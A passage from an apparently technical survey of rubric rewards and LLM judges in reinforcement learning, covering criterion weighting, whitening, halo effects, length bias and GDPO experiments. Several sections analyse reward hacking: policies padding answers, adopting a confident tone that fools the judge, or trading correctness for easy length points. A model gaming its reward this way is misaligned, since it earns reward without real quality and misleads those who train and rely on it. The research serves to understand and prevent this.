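The examples so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct and are either 0 or 1. Some systems use a graded score instead, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) shows that such a score gives each criterion a second, hidden weight. The judge in the paper must answer yes or no, and the score $D_k$ on criterion $k$ is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the average score of the answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't.

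Meeting the criterion therefore raises the expected weighted sum by $w_k \Delta_k$ instead of $w_k$. A judge might be very confident about whether an answer suggests light clothing but hesitant about whether the advice suits a six-week-old. The clothing criterion would then have the larger gain, and more influence than its stated weight implies. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the rate at which the judge credits answers that meet the criterion minus the rate at which it credits answers that don't.

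For two answers $i$ and $j$ and $K$ equally weighted criteria, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + E_{ij}$$

$S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain. The first part favours the answer that meets more criteria, and the second favours the answer whose criteria have larger gains. $E_{ij}$ is the judge's remaining noise. Suppose three criteria have gains of 5, 5 and 20. Answer $i$ meets the first two, and answer $j$ meets only the third. The first part is 10/3 in favour of $i$, but the second is 20/3 in favour of $j$, so $j$ gets the higher reward unless noise reverses the order.

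Fan and colleagues found this effect in a real judge when they used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to score answers in PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. The scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% when they favoured the worse one.

Rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to equalize the criteria's influence by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, even though they used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The proportion of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and a second dataset built from RubricHub, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. Rescaling divides each score by the gain, so if the gain is small because the judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the criterion,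 rescaling magnifies the noise. Before rescaling, the small gains had partly limited how much the judge's least reliable verdicts affected the total.

Fan and colleagues instead clip each score to the range between a typical low and a typical high score for its group of answers, so that one extreme score can't determine the ranking. On PointRubric, this raised the proportion of fully correct rankings with Mistral-7B from 75.30% to 77.22%. With the stronger judge on the RubricHub data, the proportion rose from 36.99% to 42.12%.

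Another experiment by Fan and colleagues gives more reason to doubt weights set by hand. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. The researchers treated the ranking by official total as correct and tried to recover it from the judges' scores. Although the official weights define the correct ranking, using them instead of equal weights improved the result in four of ten settings, worsened it in four and left it unchanged in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better in nine of the ten. These tests measure only how well a judge's scores reproduce a ranking by criteria met, not whether answers that meet more criteria are better.

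### Weights that allow for correlation

If correlated criteria get too much influence, a designer can lower their weights. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, *Recursive Rubric Decomposition*, that improves the criteria before lowering the weights of correlated ones. A language model splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, and filters remove criteria that overlap or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

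The method then sets the weights by whitening, a transformation that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. Adding the whitened scores with equal weights is the same as weighting the original scores by

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2} \mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For the three scores at the start of this section, the two correlated ones get weights of about 0.30 each and the independent one gets 0.40. All three effective weights are then exactly one third.

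Shen, Qiu and colleagues derive the formula from an upper bound on the probability that a rubric prefers the wrong answer. The best weights depend on how informative each criterion is, which nobody knows without labelled data, so they assume that no criterion stands out. That assumption is reasonable for judging a short story but fails for the fever rubric, where the covariance matrix contains no information about what happens to a baby who doesn't get the referral.

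Another weakness of the derivation is that its bound concerns correlation between the criteria's errors, but the method estimates $\Sigma$ from unlabelled scores. Those scores also correlate because good answers meet many criteria at once, so whitening can lower the weights of two criteria that agree because both are right.

With GPT-4o as the judge, Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges. The judge chose the better answer in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric and in 70.0% with the improved criteria and equal weights. Weights assigned by a language model raised this to 72.4%, and whitened weights to 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from better criteria, and whitened weights beat the language model's weights by about three pairs. Whitening made more difference when the method searched longer for criteria. Accuracy then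 fell to 66.3% with equal weights but barely changed with whitened weights, at 73.1%. This fits the theory, because a longer search is likely to add more criteria that correlate with existing ones.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, recalculate the weights for every group of answers during training. A judge compares each pair of answers on each criterion, which gives every answer a win rate per criterion. The raw weight of criterion $k$ is

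$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of its win rates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with criterion $\ell$. A criterion on which all the answers tie gets a raw weight of zero. The method then mixes these weights with the stated ones, so that importance still plays a part.

| Weighting of the three scores | Correlated pair, weight each | Independent score, weight | Pair, effective weight each | Independent score, effective weight |
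|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| Whitened | 30% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Spread and correlation, before mixing | 27% | 45% | 28% | 44% |

Whitening gives more weight to a criterion whose scores vary little, to bring its influence up to that of the others, whereas *MatrixReward* gives it less because it hardly separates the answers. For an independent yes-or-no criterion, whitening gives more than twice as much weight at a 5% pass rate as at 50%. The larger weight could help reinforce a rare referral, but it would equally amplify a rare mistake by the judge.

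Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, with this reward. It averaged 63.02 points on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, compared with 60.24 when they used only the stated weights and kept everything else the same. A variant that corrected for spread but not correlation scored 61.46, which suggests that both corrections help. The judge model was the same in training and evaluation, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

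In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate importance by asking a language model which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt. Whitening and the spread-based formula do not measure importance. The researchers ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and ignore the answer if it changes. The preferred criterion should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed ratio. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which reproduces all the ratios if they are consistent and gives a compromise if they are not. If $\alpha = 3$ and the model judges triage more important than each of the four home-care criteria, but ranks those four equally, the weights would be in the ratio 3:1:1:1:1. Home care would still have four-sevenths of the total weight, so comparing criteria in pairs does not undo the effect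 of splitting a dimension.

Yang and colleagues also tested other researchers' weights on the same criteria and verdicts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the rubric preferred the right answer. The importance labels, such as "essential" and "important", come from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Benchmark | Equal | Importance labels | Whitened | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
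| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Every method beats equal weights, by at most about four points. Pairwise comparison scores highest on every benchmark, but Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for revising inconsistent comparisons separately for each benchmark, which gives their method an advantage. Whitening and importance labels score almost the same, even though whitening uses only correlations and the labels use only the importance a model assigns to each criterion.

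That near-tie helps explain a result that otherwise seems to contradict the rest. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were added up. Their baseline, a flat sum with importance scores from 1 to 5, was 73.20% accurate with one judge and 73.00% with another. Whitening changed these figures to 72.20% and 73.27%. Hierarchical aggregation combines the criteria within each dimension before combining the dimensions, so a dimension gains nothing from having many criteria. It was less accurate than the flat sum with both judges, at 72.60% and 71.33%. Adding whitening to the hierarchy did not help either.

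Qian and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends more on how designers write the criteria than on how they add up the scores. That seems right for ranking. But their comparison starts from weights that already reflect importance, and Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for whitening over such weights. There is still good reason to move away from equal weights, but little reason to replace them with a sophisticated method.

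### When training changes the answers

Most of these tests rank answers that already exist, and their results don't reliably predict what happens in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using several sets of weights in the reward. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.8% with equal weights, 36.5% with whitened weights and 37.7% with pairwise weights. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the win rate was 55.5% with whitened weights and 56.2% with equal weights, although whitening had beaten equal weights in all six ranking tests.

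The effect on training can also be much larger than the ranking results suggest. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, clipping raised the proportion of RubricHub pairs that Fan and colleagues ranked correctly only from 93.4% to 94.0%. When they used the same judge to train Mistral-7B, the model averaged 52.2 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, with clipped scores and 45.8 with raw scores, compared with 43.3 before training. The results varied little across three runs. A small difference in the reward can add up over many updates, and a policy can move towards the kinds of answers the reward overrates.

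Correlations between criteria can change along the way. Suppose that coverage and conciseness have equal spread. One designer weights them 3 to 1, and another weights them 1 to 3. How closely the two totals agree depends on how the two qualities vary together in the sampled answers:

| Correlation between coverage and conciseness | Correlation between the two designers' totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
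| 0 | 0.60 |
| −0.8 | −0.38 |

Early in training, some answers may ramble and miss the point while others are both complete and brief. Completeness and brevity are then positively correlated, so either designer's weights will reward much the same answers. Once the policy has stopped rambling, covering another point usually means writing more, so the correlation can turn negative and the two sets of weights tend to favour opposite answers. Someone who compared the weights only on answers from the start of training would have concluded that the choice barely mattered.

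## Rating data: why scores on different dimensions move together

Correlated criteria influence a total score more than their weights imply, whatever causes the correlation. But the cause affects what training on that total reinforces, and three causes are common.

Scores on two dimensions may move together because the qualities themselves occur together. If a policy's more accurate answers also tend to be more complete, rewarding accuracy will reinforce completeness too, because GRPO reinforces whole answers. The exact weights on the two dimensions hardly matter as long as the qualities keep occurring together.

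The criteria may overlap in wording. If one criterion rewards thoroughness and another rewards covering the main points, a response that omits a main point loses points on both, so coverage counts for more in training than either criterion's weight alone.

Scores can also move together because the rater lets one impression colour them all, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge might credit a confident, well-organised reply about the feverish baby with a referral it doesn't contain. Training then reinforces the confident tone, and the reward rises while triage does not improve. Mahmoud and colleagues would class this as judge error, and overlapping criteria as a fault in the rubric.

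### Human raters and the halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after reviewing ratings of men for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The ratings for different traits were highly correlated, all to about the same degree. Thorndike concluded that raters had thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and had judged every trait accordingly. A rubric doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a 2010 experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn, participants graded a piece of writing with and without a rubric, and even with the rubric, they were influenced more by the writing's mechanical features than by its content.

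A school writing test in Western Australia shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) examines the rubric that about 200 trained raters used each year to mark stories by some 87,000 pupils. It had nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary, subject matter and text organisation. Raters scored seven of them from 0 to 7, including an overall "on-balance" judgement that they made first.

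The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a pupil whose nine scores are all 1, all 2 or all 3. For about 55% of pupils, at most two of the nine scores differed from the rest. Reading and mathematics scores for the same population had no such peaks.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the on-balance judgement caused the uniform scores. To test this, they had 27 raters mark 632 stories. Each rater marked only one criterion, so nine people contributed to every total and none of them knew the other scores. The scores were still uniform. The researchers concluded that a general impression was not the main cause, which goes slightly too far. A rater who marks only subject matter still reads the whole story, and nine raters may form much the same impression of it.

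The researchers next examined the rubric's wording. A story with a beginning and a complication earned a 2 for form of writing. Almost by definition, such a story also contains two connected ideas, which earned a 2 for text organisation. The researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove overlaps like this one, and 20 raters marked 300 stories with the new wording. The scores became only modestly less uniform.

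The remaining possible explanation was the grid itself, which gave most criteria the same number of levels, although no theory of how children learn to write predicts this. A rater who must choose among eight levels but can distinguish only three may rely on an overall judgement or repeat a score from another criterion. The test's developers therefore compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could tell apart, such as seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The three peaks had appeared five years in a row under the old rubric. They disappeared when about 200 raters marked some 72,000 stories with the new one, and the distribution stayed smooth for the next three years.

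The redesign probably helped, but how much is unclear, because it also replaced some of the criteria and raised their number to ten. Unequal scales can also hide uniform marking, because a rater who gives every criterion a middling score no longer produces a total that is a multiple of nine. The rubric's internal reliability, which is higher when criteria agree, fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. If that index behaves like an ordinary reliability coefficient, the average correlation between criteria fell from roughly 0.73 to 0.61. Much of the remaining correlation may be real, since the pupils were aged about 7 to 11 and varied widely in writing ability.

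A judge that rates several qualities from 1 to 5 uses the same kind of grid as the Australian raters. Rubric rewards built from yes-or-no criteria have no surplus score levels.

### Correlated scores from judge models

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judge models on a version of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in a single pass. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The answers came from models of different strength, so some of this correlation could reflect real differences in quality, but correlations that high make it unlikely that the judges were measuring five separate qualities.

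The overall verdicts did not closely follow the criterion scores, which left 26% of the variance in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Some of that will be noise. Still, this is a reason to be cautious about implicit aggregation, the method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues, because a judge's single overall rating may depend on things that aren't in the rubric.

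Other rubrics show weaker correlations. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria, with an average of about 0.60, across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. According to the paper, this suggests that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities instead of five. The average rubric score correlated at 0.80 with the pass rate on a separate set of checks, so at least part of the shared variation seems to reflect real differences in quality. But the correlated criteria weren't redundant, because three of the five could still block acceptance of attempts near the threshold.

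Conciseness tends to correlate weakly with the other dimensions. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. Four of them, including accuracy and adequacy, correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated with it at 0.40. If the overall ranking were a sum of five scores with equal variance, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.8 among the four and about 0.15 between conciseness and each of them. Conciseness would then have an effective weight of about 10%, half its stated share. Feuer and colleagues likewise found that their judges scored conciseness as a distinct quality but ignored it in the overall verdict.

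None of these correlations separates halo from real quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried to separate them using 12 judge models and 977 Brazilian student essays, each marked on five competencies. Raw scores on different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, largely because good writers are good at several things. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then correlated what the model left unexplained. These residual correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. They are a better measure of halo than the raw correlations, although overlap between the competencies would also produce them.

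Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judge models show more halo than people do. The planned comparison used different essays for judges and humans, and suggested that judges were at or above the human range. A later check on two sets of English essays, with judges and humans scoring the same traits, reversed the result. On the first set, the median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the second, the median judge had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But the human figures had been only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to human scores alone, so residual correlations from different studies are not comparable.

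### One call or many

If a judge's impression spreads from one criterion to the next, scoring each criterion in a separate call should help. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, does this. Sunkavalli tested the idea on six of the cheaper judges. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a reduction. The competencies and essays stayed the same, so the part of the correlation that disappeared probably came from marking the competencies together. The rest could still include halo, because the judge still reads the whole essay in each call, as the single-criterion raters in Australia did.

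Feuer and colleagues also scored each criterion separately. The raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models did not, so they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they had found. A stable ranking is fairly weak evidence for that, because the models could keep the same order even if the correlations between criteria fell.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training with a judge that scores all the criteria in one call and training with a judge that scores them in separate calls. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, using either a 3-billion-parameter judge or a 20-billion-parameter one. Putting all the criteria into one call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger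 models. It also made the smaller judge mark criteria as met more often, especially those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. In all eight settings, it increased the number of answer groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Separate calls led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The largest margin was 0.371 against 0.332 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

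Stronger judges seem to cope better with reading the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three low-cost commercial models on nine sets of human-labelled data, using either one call for the whole rubric or a separate call for each criterion. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracies were within five points of each other. Only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both favoured the single call. Separate calls took almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges, because a judge writes something about every criterion in either case.

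These results are consistent with Sunkavalli's, because accuracy and halo are different things. Suppose a policy's answers meet none of five criteria, and the judge wrongly credits each criterion 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, fewer than one answer in a hundred gets three or more undeserved points. If they all fall on the same answers, one in ten gets full marks. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second the judge's mistakes give some answers a far higher reward than others. Training will then reinforce whatever those answers have in common.

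### Multi-attribute reward models

Before rubric judges became common, developers trained multi-attribute reward models, which predict separate scores for several attributes of an answer. Training these models requires human ratings of each attribute, and NVIDIA published two datasets of such ratings. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, as reported in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

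| Attribute | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

All three causes could contribute to the 0.943 for correctness. Wrong answers are rarely useful. The wording also overlaps, because the *HelpSteer* (2023) guidelines define correctness as being free of mistakes and covering everything the instruction requires, and the later guidelines drew on them. The same annotators also scored both attributes.

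Agreement between annotators is a rough check for shared errors. In the final data, it was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect. If this figure works like a correlation, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. If errors on the two attributes were independent, the averages couldn't correlate above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were really the same thing. The observed correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that annotators who misjudged one attribute tended to misjudge the other in the same direction, because of a halo effect or the overlapping definitions.

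A reward model trained on such ratings can inherit these correlations. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), includes a correction for verbosity. It works in four steps:

1. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model predicts 19 scores for an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
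2. The method subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each score $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_v$$

3. It chooses each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has a rank correlation of zero with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback.
4. A second network reads the prompt and sets the weights for adding up the adjusted scores.

With ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations, $\lambda_i$ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity. For the human helpfulness ratings, the correction would subtract about 0.27 points per point of verbosity in HelpSteer, but only 0.10 in HelpSteer2, so its size depends heavily on the reference data. If longer answers in that data are better because they contain more, the correction also penalises useful content. A correlation of zero across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee a correlation of zero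 within the groups of answers that GRPO compares.

*reward-lens* (2026) provides tools for looking inside reward models and tests them on several, including ArmoRM and Skywork, which gives a single score. Skywork's preference between two answers is settled about 90% of the way through its layers. ArmoRM's is settled earlier, at a point that varies much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to its weighting network. On 95 pairs of answers chosen to test verbosity, ArmoRM's rewards differed by 0.05 on average, well within its usual range of 0.02 to 0.10. This doesn't show how well ArmoRM's correction for verbosity works, because the answers in a pair can differ in more than length.

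A newer kind of model scores whatever criteria the user supplies, instead of a fixed set of attributes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for every criterion in one request and write no explanation. The language-model judges they were compared with cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Replacing one kind of judge with the other may therefore leave the same mistakes in the reward.

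### Length as a shared cause

Different judges could make the same mistakes because they all respond to something other than quality. *From Many Voices to One* describes a method that treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared confounders and estimates the two separately. Its main example of a confounder is length.

Length can affect many criteria as well as many judges. A longer answer has more room to meet presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and it may also look more thorough to a judge. The fever rubric shows why length could be the most efficient thing to optimize. In the earlier example, the best use of one unit of effort was to improve on an easy home-care criterion, which added 0.60/13 to the reward. Suppose instead that the policy uses that unit to write longer answers, and that this raises the pass rate of all five criteria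 by 0.10. The reward then rises by 1.30/13, more than twice as much. Writing longer answers would be the best use of effort whenever it raised every pass rate by more than about 0.05.

A conciseness criterion helps only if its weight is large enough. With a weight of 2 and a pass rate that falls by 0.30 for each unit of extra length, it would remove 0.60 of the 1.30 points. The remaining 0.70 is more than the 0.60 from the easy criterion. The weight would have to exceed 4.3 before extra length lowered the reward. If a designer gives conciseness a modest weight, its effective weight may be even smaller, as in the Java summaries.

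The evidence on how strongly length affects scores is mixed. In HelpSteer2, length has a correlation of only 0.085 with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that length did not sway their annotators much. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives more cause for concern, because predictors that use only surface features reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Guessing would match 50% of labels that pick the better of two answers, so for those labels only the upper end of that range is notable.

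Length can also be harmful even when its correlation with helpfulness is weak. In HelpSteer2, an extra 1,066 characters (one standard deviation) goes with about 0.11 more points of helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. That difference is very small, but a language model can add 1,066 characters far more easily than it can become more accurate. Checking whether answers do grow in this way requires records of training runs.

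### What changes once the policy changes

These correlations all describe existing answers, so the 0.11 points may not apply to an answer that a policy has padded. Longer answers in the dataset may be more helpful because a better model wrote them or because they contain more information, and padding does not improve the model or add information. Similarly, accuracy and completeness may correlate at 0.9 across models of different strength, but when a single policy has limited training signal, using it to improve one may leave less for improving the other.

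The two HelpSteer datasets show how quickly such correlations can change. Coherence predicted helpfulness less well in the second dataset than in the first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models used for the second dataset, whose answers were nearly all coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average). The prompts and the annotation process also changed, so the models may not account for the whole shift. Coherence would matter again if training made a policy ramble.

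A judge's accuracy on existing answers does not fully predict how useful its scores are for training. Zhang and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 and found that the ratings were not consistently more accurate. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet policies trained on those ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because finer scores produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from.

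## Training experiments that vary the weights

Incentive theory predicts that a policy will earn easy points before hard ones unless the weights make up for the difference in difficulty. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested how much the weights have to change. They trained language models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, giving each answer one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A program can check both, so judge error does not affect the results.

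### Correctness against length

Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of its 500 training steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not reliably move that share in the expected direction. The answers clearly got longer only at a weight of 0.25.

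With equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn one point. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 puts the correct answer ahead, so the reward ranks finished answers sensibly, but the trained policy behaves almost as it did with equal weights. Similarly, in the fever example, a triage weight above 8 ranked the answers correctly, but the weight had to exceed 12 before triage became the best use of effort.

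Under GRPO, some weight changes also have no effect. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the short answers get the same advantage at any length weight above zero. It is unclear how often this happened, because the training procedure also discarded some uninformative groups.

Liu and colleagues got better results with a conditioned reward, which gave the length point only to correct answers. In a group with no correct answer, length therefore no longer affected the reward. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME results with GRPO and with GDPO, the researchers' variant of GRPO.

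| Length point goes to | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, over-length | GDPO, accuracy | GDPO, over-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short, correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit. Compared with that baseline, rewarding every short answer lowered accuracy under both algorithms, while the conditioned reward with GDPO raised it by 2.3 points. That gain is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem. On four other benchmarks, conditioning the reward changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

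Conditioning also made the length weight work as intended, so lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers. The same rule would fix the fever example without changing the weights. If home-care points counted only in answers that give the referral, answer A would keep its 5/13, answer B would drop to zero, and training would reinforce A.

### Normalizing each reward separately

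GRPO adds up the rewards and then standardizes the total within the group. GDPO standardizes each reward within the group first, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results, and then rescales the sum across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues explain the difference using an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards.

| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the final rescaling |
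|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

(The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because this version of the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of answers.) Under GRPO, winning on both rewards counts for no more than winning on one, whereas GDPO distinguishes the two cases. GDPO still leaves some ties, however. Liu and colleagues suggest that it would distinguish three answers that each earn exactly one of the two points, but with equal weights, each answer's two standardized scores are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the answers stay tied.

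Another of their experiments, on tool use, shows how much the scale of each reward matters. Models received between −3 and 3 points for making correct calls to outside software, and 0 or 1 for using the required format. Liu and colleagues ran each method five times. GRPO raised a small model's rate of correct formatting from 4.74% to 76.33%, and GDPO raised it to 80.66%. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the rate was 0%, although correctness still improved. This is probably because groups differing only in format then produced very small advantages, while groups differing in correctness produced large ones.

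Separate normalization still lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. In the fever example, the two A answers score higher on triage, which has weight 5, but the two B answers score higher on four criteria with a combined weight of 8, so the B answers still get the higher advantage. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, makes the same objection about safety: an answer that commits a violation can still have a positive advantage if it scores well enough on other criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) normalizes whole dimensions so that each counts equally, which would leave the A and B answers tied.

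Giving every reward the same spread can also weaken the most important one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, lists four attempts at GDPO-style training, none of which beat a baseline that gave the secondary rewards only for correct answers. It attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal. One of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method. However, the recommendation to condition secondary rewards on correctness is consistent with the NVIDIA results.

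### Rewards that compete

In an older experiment, small changes in weight had large effects. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer factual questions from supplied passages. They trained three reward models, for relevance, factuality and completeness, on errors that human annotators had marked in sample answers. They kept the weights on factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3 and varied the weight on relevance.

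| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The relevance and factuality scores are the fractions of text segments in which the reward models found no error, while the completeness score has no fixed scale. A higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter, less complete and less factual, because it led the policy to draw less on the passages.

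Two differences may explain why the weights had more effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment than in NVIDIA's. Each part of a sentence earned or lost a relevance point, so the policy could always gain a little relevance by giving up a little completeness. In the NVIDIA experiment, an answer already under the length limit earned no more reward for being shorter. Wu and colleagues also used PPO, an older algorithm that does not divide the rewards by their spread within a group.

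The three rewards also conflicted during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell first and rose later. To see what happens to a quality that the reward leaves out, Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time. Without the factuality reward, the fraction of sentences free of factual errors fell from 0.735 before training to 0.640. Without the relevance reward, relevance fell from 0.514 to 0.249 and the answers nearly doubled in length, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Completeness rose from 0.065 to 0.123 even without its own reward, but reached 0.266 with all three.

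These results fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model better than the claim that omitted qualities always decline. An unrewarded quality got worse in two cases and improved in the third, where the remaining rewards apparently supported it. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, which are right only about 70% to 78% of the time, but the drop in relevance and the doubling in length are too large for that to matter much.

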